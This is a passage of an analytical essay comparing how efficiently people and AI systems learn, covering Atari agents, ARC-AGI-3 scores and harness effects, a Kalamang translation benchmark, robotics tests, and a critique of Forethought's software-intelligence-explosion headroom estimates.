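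However, the program had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of the picture a person sees, and it described rules in much the same language the researchers had used to write the games, so the right answer was always among the possibilities it considered. The experiment shows that with a suitable prior, a machine can learn at human speed using known methods of inference, but the researchers had to write that prior by hand.

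EfficientZero V2, the Atari program that Knoche cites, has no such help. Wang and colleagues (2024) started it from random numbers and let it play each game for about two hours. Its performance is usually given as a normalised score,

(program − random player) / (human − random player)

so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The human scores come from a professional tester who had also practised each game for about two hours. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, and its median was 1.29.

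The average combines very uneven results. The program scored seven times as much as the tester in Asterix and three times as much in Crazy Climber, where points come often and fast reactions help. In Private Eye, where a player searches a large map for clues and rarely earns points, the program scored 100 and the tester about 70,000. The program scored lower than the tester in 11 of the 26 games. Most of these require exploring a maze or carrying out a long plan before scoring, where a person who recognises a door or a diver knows where to start.

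Rewards for novelty can make up for some of this missing knowledge. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) used them to beat the human tester on all 57 games in a larger set, including those where earlier programs had failed. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or 42 years of continuous play, to beat the tester on the last game. Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues cut that by a factor of 200, to about eleven weeks. This supports Knoche's view that researchers can save a lot of data with familiar methods once they try, though eleven weeks is still some 900 times as long as the tester practised.

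### Practice in imagination

EfficientZero V2 needs only two hours of real play because it practises far more inside its world model. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learns without playing the real game at all. It trained a simulator of Minecraft on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the simulator. It became the first program to learn purely from recordings how to obtain diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps. It succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, but it used a hundredth as much data as earlier programs that learned from recordings. The simulator needed records of the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, and it learned how the Minecraft world behaves from the rest of the video.

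Byrnes accepts that imagined practice is valuable to an engineer with plenty of chips and little data. He objects only when a comparison between a program and a person leaves out that practice, such as AlphaZero's 40 million games.

One reply is that sample efficiency, by definition, counts only data from the outside world. If people learn more from each real game by thinking about it afterwards, that is part of their sample efficiency, and the same standard should apply to a program. Imagined games would then count as computation rather than data.

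The reply is right about the definition, but Byrnes is right that the brain must be doing something different. Imagining 40 million games of chess at one a minute would take 76 years without sleep. Brains can replay experience faster than that, and recordings from sleeping rats show them replaying a path through a maze perhaps ten times faster than they ran it. A person who did this for all eight hours of every night would gain five hours of replay for each waking hour, which is useful but far too little to replace millions of games.

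People may get more from each imagined attempt because they imagine in large steps. Someone planning a trip thinks of getting to the station and catching the train, not of each footstep. Most world models predict one small step at a time, so a long plan takes many predictions, and their errors accumulate. A commenter on Knoche's post considers imagining in large steps an important missing piece, and asked Byrnes whether unconscious simulation might also run orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes finds that implausible. Until someone builds a world model that plans in large steps across many kinds of task, imagined practice will mostly narrow the data gap between models and humans by using more computation.

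### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a new game

Language models already know about doors, keys and gravity, so they should have less trouble than Atari programs with unfamiliar games. To test this, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on novel puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a set of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and use no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

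Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve all the games means that each game met this threshold, which is weaker than claiming that a typical person can solve them all. The human standard for each level is the number of moves made by a player near the middle of those who completed it.

If that player needed h moves and a model needs a, the model's score for the level is

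S = (h/a)²

with a maximum of 1.15. Taking twice as many moves as the human therefore earns 25 per cent. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has made five times as many moves as the human median, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4 per cent or more.

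A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score nearly 7 per cent. The top score at release in March was 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, the foundation published a revised paper with a less demanding human standard, and the top score became 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

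Models then improved quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post from the summer, put Opus 4.8 at 1.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which had the same kind of memory as earlier models. A player who finished every level in about a quarter more moves than the human standard would get the same score. The run of 55 games cost $26,000, or about $475 a game.

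### Why 99.9 per cent is a different measurement

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 per cent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it passes to its next turn. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and condenses the record when it grows too long. The table shows Astra's scores in per cent at four settings for how much the model reasons.

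| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |

With the better memory, extra reasoning makes almost no difference. Under the Standard harness, Astra apparently spent much of its effort working out things it had already understood. ARC Prize also states that Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. That must refer to the harness with better memory, because a model that did so well under the Standard harness would have scored far above 62.7.

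OpenAI had complained about memory in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved any level after the first under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's score of 38.3 per cent under OpenAI's settings with its official 7.8 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software written for the benchmark.

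Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around the model. The harness can't fully explain that score, since Sol scored far below 99.9 with similar settings. But the right comparison for measuring progress since March is 0.50 with 62.7, because comparing 0.50 with 99.9 would count a better model and a better memory as one improvement. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

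### What a high score leaves out

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark counts the moves a model makes in a new game but not the practice that prepared it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could beat the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, it gave the model only numbers, yet the model's reasoning referred to the colours those numbers represent in the published puzzles.

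Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar games. The Decoder cites results from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 did no better than Anthropic's Fable 5 or another company's Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less common way. Astra came out even later, so it may also have been trained on similar games. The official ARC-AGI-3 games are private and deliberately differ from the public ones, so memorising answers can't explain Astra's score, but extensive practice at inferring the rules of small games might. Human players have often practised on many video games too, but not on millions of them.

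Another complication is that people see the puzzles, while most models read them as text. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained a small image network from scratch on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, using only the published training puzzles and computer-generated variations on them. The network scored about 60 per cent, close to the average person. Treating each puzzle as a picture gave it some of the advantage that eyesight gives people.

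ARC Prize found that during a game, Astra writes down the rules as short logical statements and invents its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Tsividis and colleagues, by contrast, had to supply their program with a language for describing games. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system a genuine advance but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects it to work best where a program can check the answer, and worse on open-ended real-world tasks.

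### A language from one grammar book

A rare language provides a different kind of test, because even a model trained on most of the internet has seen almost none of that language. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) chose Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak on an island off western New Guinea. In their benchmark, MTOB, the model gets a prompt containing a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and then has to translate new sentences. One of the researchers, who didn't know the language, studied the same material and took the same test.

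The scores below measure how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Learner | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |
| Best models in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025), half the book | 46.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025), whole book | 46.7 | 50.8 |

Google reported in 2024 that human judges rated Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into Kalamang almost as highly as the human learner's, but rated its translations into English clearly lower. So by 2025, models needed only minutes to learn to translate a new language from one book nearly as well as one motivated adult could.

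It's less clear that the models learned from the grammar. Aycock and colleagues (2025) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The human learner presumably used both. Llama's score also fell from 54.0 to 50.8 when it received the second half of the book, which suggests that the additional explanations didn't help it much. Newer models will be harder to test this way, because the grammar is free to read online and may be in their training data.

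### What it costs to add a lasting skill

Astra's knowledge of a game and Llama's knowledge of Kalamang both disappear when the prompt does. To give a model a skill that lasts across conversations, a developer normally changes its parameters. Patel's case rests largely on the hundreds of experts and many repeated attempts this requires. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much more training than people to learn a new skill. Even if pretraining does for models what evolution did for people, a model has already finished pretraining when it starts learning the skill.

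The way developers train models by reward accounts for much of the repetition. One common method, called GRPO, has a model attempt a task many times and gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training makes the attempts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of 100 attempts, but less than a 1 per cent chance of failing all of 500. Each result also tells the model at most one bit, that the attempt worked or that it didn't, while a teacher can show a student which line of a proof went wrong. Developers can have a stronger model grade every word of an attempt, which gives much more information, but only if they have a stronger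 model.

Patel's figures describe what companies do, and companies have reasons to use more data than a model needs. A model's attempts at a task cost less money than a human student's time. A company also wants its model to handle every kind of legal document customers might send, so it hires hundreds of experts partly for variety and reliability. A student who has learned to write one kind of contract can't reliably handle that range either. Patel bases his account of the industry on data companies' job advertisements, and nobody has published a measurement of how many experts a skill requires.

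A model can sometimes improve a lot with very little data. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model by reinforcement learning on a single problem, and its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36 to about 74 per cent. One problem can't teach that much mathematics, so the model had almost certainly acquired the ability in pretraining, and reinforcement learning trained it to use that ability. Models need much more data to learn skills they lack altogether.

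Models can also need a lot of text to learn new facts. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the contents of 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens. Before this training, the model answered 39 per cent of multiple-choice questions about them correctly, and training on the texts themselves didn't help. The researchers then had a larger model write 455 million tokens of new text about the people and ideas in the collection, about 350 times the length of the originals. After training on this, the Llama model got 56 per cent right. A person who had read the collection once would probably have done better.

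### Driving and robots

Driving and robotics are Patel's clearest examples of skills that people learn quickly and keep. A teenager learns to drive with 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems train on data from whole fleets of cars, and the gap stays large even after counting the teenager's earlier experience. But the teenager and the self-driving car reach different levels of skill. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, while Waymo reports far fewer injuries per mile for its cars than for human drivers.

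A company also needs many miles just to find out how safe its cars are. Kalra and Paddock (2016) at the RAND Corporation worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at rate λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm), and setting that to 0.05 gives

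m = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is more than Waymo's cars had driven by themselves in total. So some of the fleet data in the published ratios is evidence of safety rather than data the software needed to learn to drive. Still, a new driver brakes for a mattress in the road without ever having seen one there. Developers of driverless cars collect so many miles partly because they can't rely on their software to handle such rare events the first time.

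Patel points out that a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with the same robot. The robot's body therefore can't be the main obstacle. However, the human operator has decades of experience with her own hands, so she starts out already knowing how to pick things up.

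Pretraining has narrowed this gap for single tasks. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. The model could then learn a simple new task from about 5 hours of demonstrations and a complicated one from 100 or more. The 5 hours is close to what a person needs for a simple task, but π0 learned only one narrow job each time, while the human operator can go on to do almost anything.

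General-purpose language models have now tried controlling robots with even less practice. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which the firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid. Each model wrote programs to move the robot and had five practice runs per task to develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. Artificial Analysis then tested it in rooms with a different layout and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at the toy piano and abacus tasks. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse.

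None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes between them. They could lift a box only by pressing it between the robot's palms. Part of the difficulty may come from the controls, which a model has to operate by writing code. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, with no change to the model. Still, these models could work out an abacus in five tries but couldn't learn to grip a plate, which people do without thinking.

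### Learning that lasts

The gap between humans and trained models has clearly narrowed for learning within a prompt. In the six months after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best score under comparable conditions rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent, and a model with a better memory needed fewer moves than the typical successful player. Regardless of how much similar practice their training included, these models can now work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world about as fast as a person can. This weakens the part of Patel's argument that depends on how trained models handle new tasks. His example of a new programming language is also a poor one, because a current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

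Learning that persists in the parameters has no comparable record of improvement, and it works differently from learning within a prompt. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models usually couldn't answer when asked what B is, but could when the same sentence was in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference across several kinds of inference. They reduced it by having a model spell out in its prompt what a new text implied, then adding those conclusions to its training data. Learning within a prompt can thus improve learning in the parameters, though this takes more computation.

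For many purposes, a long enough prompt might make lasting changes unnecessary. Several current models accept a million tokens, about as much language as a person hears and reads in 25 days at Patel's rate. Condensing older material makes room for more but loses detail. Notes can be kept indefinitely, like the humanoid's saved instructions, and they work well for facts and procedures. They work much less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to hold a wet plate.

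## What the gap implies for how far and how fast AI software could improve

Forecasters have used human learning to estimate how much AI software could improve once AI systems do AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips, which makes them better researchers and speeds up further progress. How far this could go depends on headroom, meaning how much more efficient learning could become before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate the headroom in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from the amount of computation used in a human lifetime.

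### From a human lifetime to a number

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training these systems took 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest developer to manage by the end of the decade. A person's lifetime learning takes about 1e24 FLOP on the central estimate of the brain's speed. If the AI and the person are equally good at research, the person learned using a ten-thousandth of the computation, so AI software could improve by 4 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a brain. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

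The comparison requires an AI that gets as much research out of each operation as an expert's brain does, and the scenario is chosen to fit that requirement. A company with 1e21 FLOP per second could run the equivalent of a million brains at 1e15 FLOP per second each. Divided among 1,000 research posts, that is 1,000 brains per post, close to the 900 that 30 copies running at 30 times human speed would provide. Some of the AI's training will also have gone into encyclopaedic knowledge that no researcher has, so the gap for research ability alone would be smaller.

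Uncertainty about the brain alone is enough to produce the full range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, even with no uncertainty about the AI's training. The table shows the gap at several values of each. The lowest AI figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Human lifetime learning | AI trained with 5e26 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | 4.7 | 6 | 7 |
| 1e24 FLOP | 2.7 | 4 | 5 |
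| 1e26 FLOP | 0.7 | 2 | 3 |

The 1e29 figure comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note published a few months earlier. It assumes that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 in training computation by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The gap to the brain was therefore 5 orders of magnitude in March 2025 and 4 in August, but the change did not reflect any new findings about the brain.

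The more computation the first automated researchers need for their training, the more room they have to improve. If they were language models trained with 1e28 FLOP, Byrnes's low estimate of the brain's computation would widen the gap to a little over 5 orders of magnitude. But Byrnes expects the first automated researchers to learn much as a brain does, in which case they would have closed most of the gap before the intelligence explosion began.

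### Seven ways to improve on the brain

The brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible, so Forethought adds seven further sources of improvement.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
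| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

AI systems could gain from training on more relevant material than a human expert learns from. An expert in machine learning studies for at most eight hours a day, and spends much of that time on subjects like poetry and history. Better material could also help. Davidson and Houlden point out that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and that AI systems could write even better lessons.

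The brain's physical constraints include slow signals that have to travel through a three-dimensional organ. A brain also can't reuse the same weights in several places the way a convolutional network does, and each synapse changes according to what happens near it. The figure for human variation comes from a rough estimate that doubling the computation in lifetime learning adds 30 IQ points, which would make a gain of 100 points equivalent to about 10 times as much computation. Evolution is also a blind search that sometimes settles on poor designs, so the basic algorithm could probably be better. Finally, people have to coordinate in words, while copies of an AI could share their internal activity directly. This would make a team more capable, but it isn't clear that it belongs in an estimate of one learner's efficiency.

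The lower figures combine to about 4 orders of magnitude and the upper ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper total to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted under more than one heading. They had first totalled the upper figures as 12. When a reader found the mistake, Davidson corrected the total to 14 but kept the reduced figure at 10, so that figure is a judgement and doesn't follow from the list.

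AI software could improve by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude before matching the brain's efficiency and by another 4 to 10 beyond that, for a total of 6 to 16. Davidson and Houlden convert this to years using *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude equals about a year of progress at recent rates.

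More than half of the room for improvement comes from guesses about learners better than any that exist. If the brain were the limit, software could advance by two to six years' worth of recent progress, and no simulation could produce ten years' worth.

### Saving computation by using more data

The largest item on the list comes from treating the brain as a badly undertrained language model. Davidson and Houlden count each of the brain's 1e14 synapses as a parameter and each second of a thirty-year life as one piece of data, about 1e9 in all. At the Chinchilla balance of 20 tokens per parameter, a network that size would need 2e15 pieces of data, which would take a person more than 60 million years to collect. By this standard, a much smaller learner with more data could do equally well with far less computation.

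The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows how the saving arises. For a network with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens, the error beyond what a perfect predictor would make is

406/(1e14)^0.34 + 411/(1e9)^0.28 ≈ 0.007 + 1.24

Almost all of the brain-sized network's error comes from the shortage of data. The model that reaches the same total error with the least compute has about 250 million parameters and trains on about 8 billion tokens, which takes 1.3e19 FLOP. Training the brain-sized network would take 6e23 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times as much. Tamay Besiroglu, in a calculation for Forethought, estimated a similar reduction in compute of 4.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000 times.

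But a model with 250 million parameters is about the size of BERT, and nobody thinks BERT could match a person, so the law evidently doesn't describe brains. The saving might still be roughly right if the brain followed a curve of the same shape with much lower error, but nobody has measured such a curve. Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may have a completely different balance, and their lower figure for this item is only a factor of 10.

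The model that needs less computation also needs about eight times as much data as the brain-sized network. The largest possible improvement over the brain therefore saves computation by being less sample-efficient. On this account, people learn from little data partly because their brains are very large for the length of their lives, and the ideal learner would be less like people in this respect than today's models are.

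The estimate of headroom covers only computation and doesn't use the gap in data, although the two gaps happen to be similar in size. If a discovery let models learn from as little text as a child does, they might need just as much computation as before, or more. Knoche expects most savings in data to increase the computation needed. Software could also become thousands of times more compute-efficient while models still needed trillions of tokens. One reader made a related objection to Forethought's treatment of all software progress as a single quantity, saying that a forecast should at least separate efficiency from quality.

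### How the ceiling enters the simulation

Forethought's model follows software through a series of doublings. If one doubling takes a time T, the next takes

T × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, and p measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. With the median values of r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last.

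Headroom matters because Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. Starting from r₀, r reaches 1 when software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling. Progress speeds up until that point, then slows. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software improves before progress slows.

| Starting value of r | Headroom of 6 | Headroom of 11 | Headroom of 16 |
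|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 (highest) | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

At the median value of r, raising the limit on software improvement by an order of magnitude prolongs the acceleration by only a sixth of an order of magnitude. The limit matters much more if returns to research are high, because software then improves enough to approach it.

Davidson and Houlden derive r by adjusting an estimate from Epoch AI, which found that the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They raise this to 2.8 because efficient training also yields more capable models, and to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They then reduce it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers have so far benefited from designing methods for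 ever larger machines.

The final adjustment lowers r to 1.2, on the grounds that returns will worsen as software approaches the ceiling. It assumes that the ceiling is 10 orders of magnitude away and that researchers will cover 3 of them before AI takes over the research. The distance to the ceiling therefore affects the forecast twice. If it were 6 orders of magnitude, the same adjustment would lower r to 0.85, and progress would slow from the start.

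### What the simulation predicts

Each run also needs a starting speed. Five AI researchers guessed that the automated workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which implies a typical factor of about 10 for software. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easier discoveries. They did many runs, each time drawing the starting speed, r, p and the headroom at random from their ranges.

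In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software improvements alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and within four months in about 40 per cent. They produced at least ten years of progress within one year in about 20 per cent of runs, and within four months in about 10 per cent. A year of progress means the amount developers recently achieved in a year through better software and more computation combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement at the recent rate.

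The advance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years at recent rates of progress. A software intelligence explosion would start from systems that already match human researchers, so another advance of that size could take them well past human ability in many fields.

The forecast of three years of progress in one year barely depends on the ceiling. When Davidson raised the top of the range above the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the probability of that forecast hardly changed, while the probability of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points. The ten-year forecast is more sensitive because it requires at least 10 orders of magnitude of headroom and returns that stay high for most of the way. Human learning is therefore more relevant to the ten-year forecast, but that forecast also relies more on guesses about what lies beyond the brain.

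In another version, where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, apparently because Davidson and Houlden started with a higher r and 3 more orders of magnitude of headroom. All the versions leave out growth in the number of chips used for training and experiments during the explosion. Davidson told a reader that tripling that number would make progress two or three times as fast but wouldn't prolong the explosion much, because progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1.

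### How much the ceiling rests on guesswork

Readers' most serious complaint was that the paper looks more rigorous than its evidence justifies. One asked why better learning material might bring a gain of up to 300 times and not 3 million, since the known laws of physics permit either. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people with relevant knowledge, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He called the figure for a better basic algorithm "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's. He still defended the exercise because readers can put their own numbers into its simple mathematics, and because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements.

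That defence is fair, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the upper limit. Human learning is evidence that AI software has some room to improve before it matches the brain. The evidence for room beyond that consists of plausible reasons why the brain isn't perfect, and the size of that further improvement is estimated by judgement.

Another reader thought the estimated gains from better teaching were too high. Evolution has probably optimised how infants build their first understanding of the world, so schools could do little to shorten that stage. If even one year in a thirty-year education can't be compressed, better material and better use of time can together save at most a factor of 30, whereas Forethought allows up to 3,000. The objection doesn't affect the estimate for the undertrained brain, which makes up a larger part of the total.

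Past progress offers little guidance on how far AI software could improve. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and did not find much larger gains over any period. Davidson and Houlden first gave this as a reason to doubt that the limit is far away. A reader pointed out that it measures how little computation developers need to match an old model, whereas the question is how much better a model they could train with the same computation. Reductions in computation must have a hard limit, because nobody could train a capable AI with a handful of operations. Davidson agreed that this weakens the case for a nearby limit, and said he knew of no data on how much better models get when computation is held fixed.

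The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution produced. He estimated that physics allows about 6 orders of magnitude more computation per joule than the brain achieves. But that is a limit on the energy each operation takes, and we can infer little from it about how many operations a learner needs.

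### A ceiling doesn't show the way up

Even a well-measured ceiling would show only how good learning could become. The simulation uses r to represent the difficulty of getting there, but r comes from past improvements to existing methods, which don't show how hard it would be to find a learning algorithm like the brain's. Engineers who keep refining transformers might steadily approach the brain's efficiency, or they might run out of refinements while still thousands of times short of it.

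Davidson and Houlden say their assumption that r falls in a straight line could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, if further gains require enormous experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. They also don't model a radical change of method, or the possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI takes over research. As a result, they expect to underestimate the chance of both very large and very small explosions.

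Byrnes forecasts a sudden breakthrough, which is the kind of advance they leave out. An average of past gains can't predict when such a discovery will happen or rule it out. Forethought thinks that 30 years of progress in a single year would need either 30 orders of magnitude of headroom or a change of this sort, and finds the change more likely. Human learning is some evidence that a better method exists, so it supports a sudden jump at least as well as a smooth climb.

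### Whether a shortage of experiments would end the explosion

Erdil and Barnett think that the explosion would run out of experiments long before it reached any ceiling. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that progress in AI research takes both thought and experiments, and that extra thought can replace missing experiments only up to a point. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is research labour and C is computation for experiments, both relative to their starting levels and equally important, then the combined research input is

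R = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ = 1, which makes the formula √(LC). Multiplying labour by 900 with the same chips then multiplies research input by 30, before allowing for researchers getting in each other's way. Erdil and Barnett suggest a σ of 0.7, from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, even infinitely many researchers could multiply research input by only about 5. Erdil and Barnett conclude that the explosion would end before software had improved tenfold.

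They also observe that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computation and the fastest software progress of the fields they studied, each about three- to fourfold a year. Programming tools have also automated much of the research work without causing an explosion. They admit that this evidence is poor and that AI research might be an exception.

Factories are a weak guide to AI research, because researchers who are short of chips can design smaller experiments or choose them more carefully. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought that a tenth of the computation would slow them by only 40 per cent, which suggests a milder bottleneck than the one in Forethought's model. But they were imagining a modest change to their present jobs, and nobody has experience of 900 times as much labour on the same chips. Epoch AI's later essay *the missing half of ai futurism debates*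 calls very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "quite plausible", and finds that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

Some algorithms also show their advantage only in large training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. Forethought's 2026 article on data bottlenecks suggests that this could halve r and stop progress from accelerating. The 2025 model already cuts r by nearly half for a similar reason, and a further halving would lower it from 1.2 to 0.6.

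Sample efficiency is relevant to this dispute, but neither side models it. A researcher who learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them, so a shortage of chips would slow AI systems that learn inefficiently more than it would slow people. If those systems found a way to learn as efficiently as people do, the shortage would ease.

### Whether inefficient learners can find an efficient algorithm

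Davidson also acknowledged in 2025 that the model, like most work on intelligence explosions, paid too little attention to data. A reader had asked where automated researchers would find more of it, since there isn't another internet's worth to train on. The 2026 article addresses that problem by arguing that AI systems could find a sample-efficient learning algorithm even if they don't learn that efficiently themselves.

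Forethought starts from the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. The systems would still learn inefficiently, so people could keep doing the work for which little data exists. Together, the people and AI systems might provide ten times as much useful labour as the people alone, enough to make software progress about three times as fast.

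The researchers could then try four routes to better sample efficiency. They could improve the algorithms that train a model from scratch, or extend in-context learning so that a model forms new internal concepts as it works, instead of storing everything as words. They could also have models generate practice material from a small amount of real data, or search in parallel for entirely new approaches. Forethought expects some combination to reach human sample efficiency or better. It is unsure whether training from scratch will, because nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of that training has improved so far.

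Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would probably work elsewhere, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was first developed for language and now handles images, sound and robots. Like Byrnes, Forethought also points to the human brain's success at tasks unknown on the savannah. These examples are all successes chosen in hindsight, and the transformer has so far helped robotics less than programming. Still, a company could test each new algorithm on tasks very different from those it was developed on, a step that had no equivalent in the brain's evolution.

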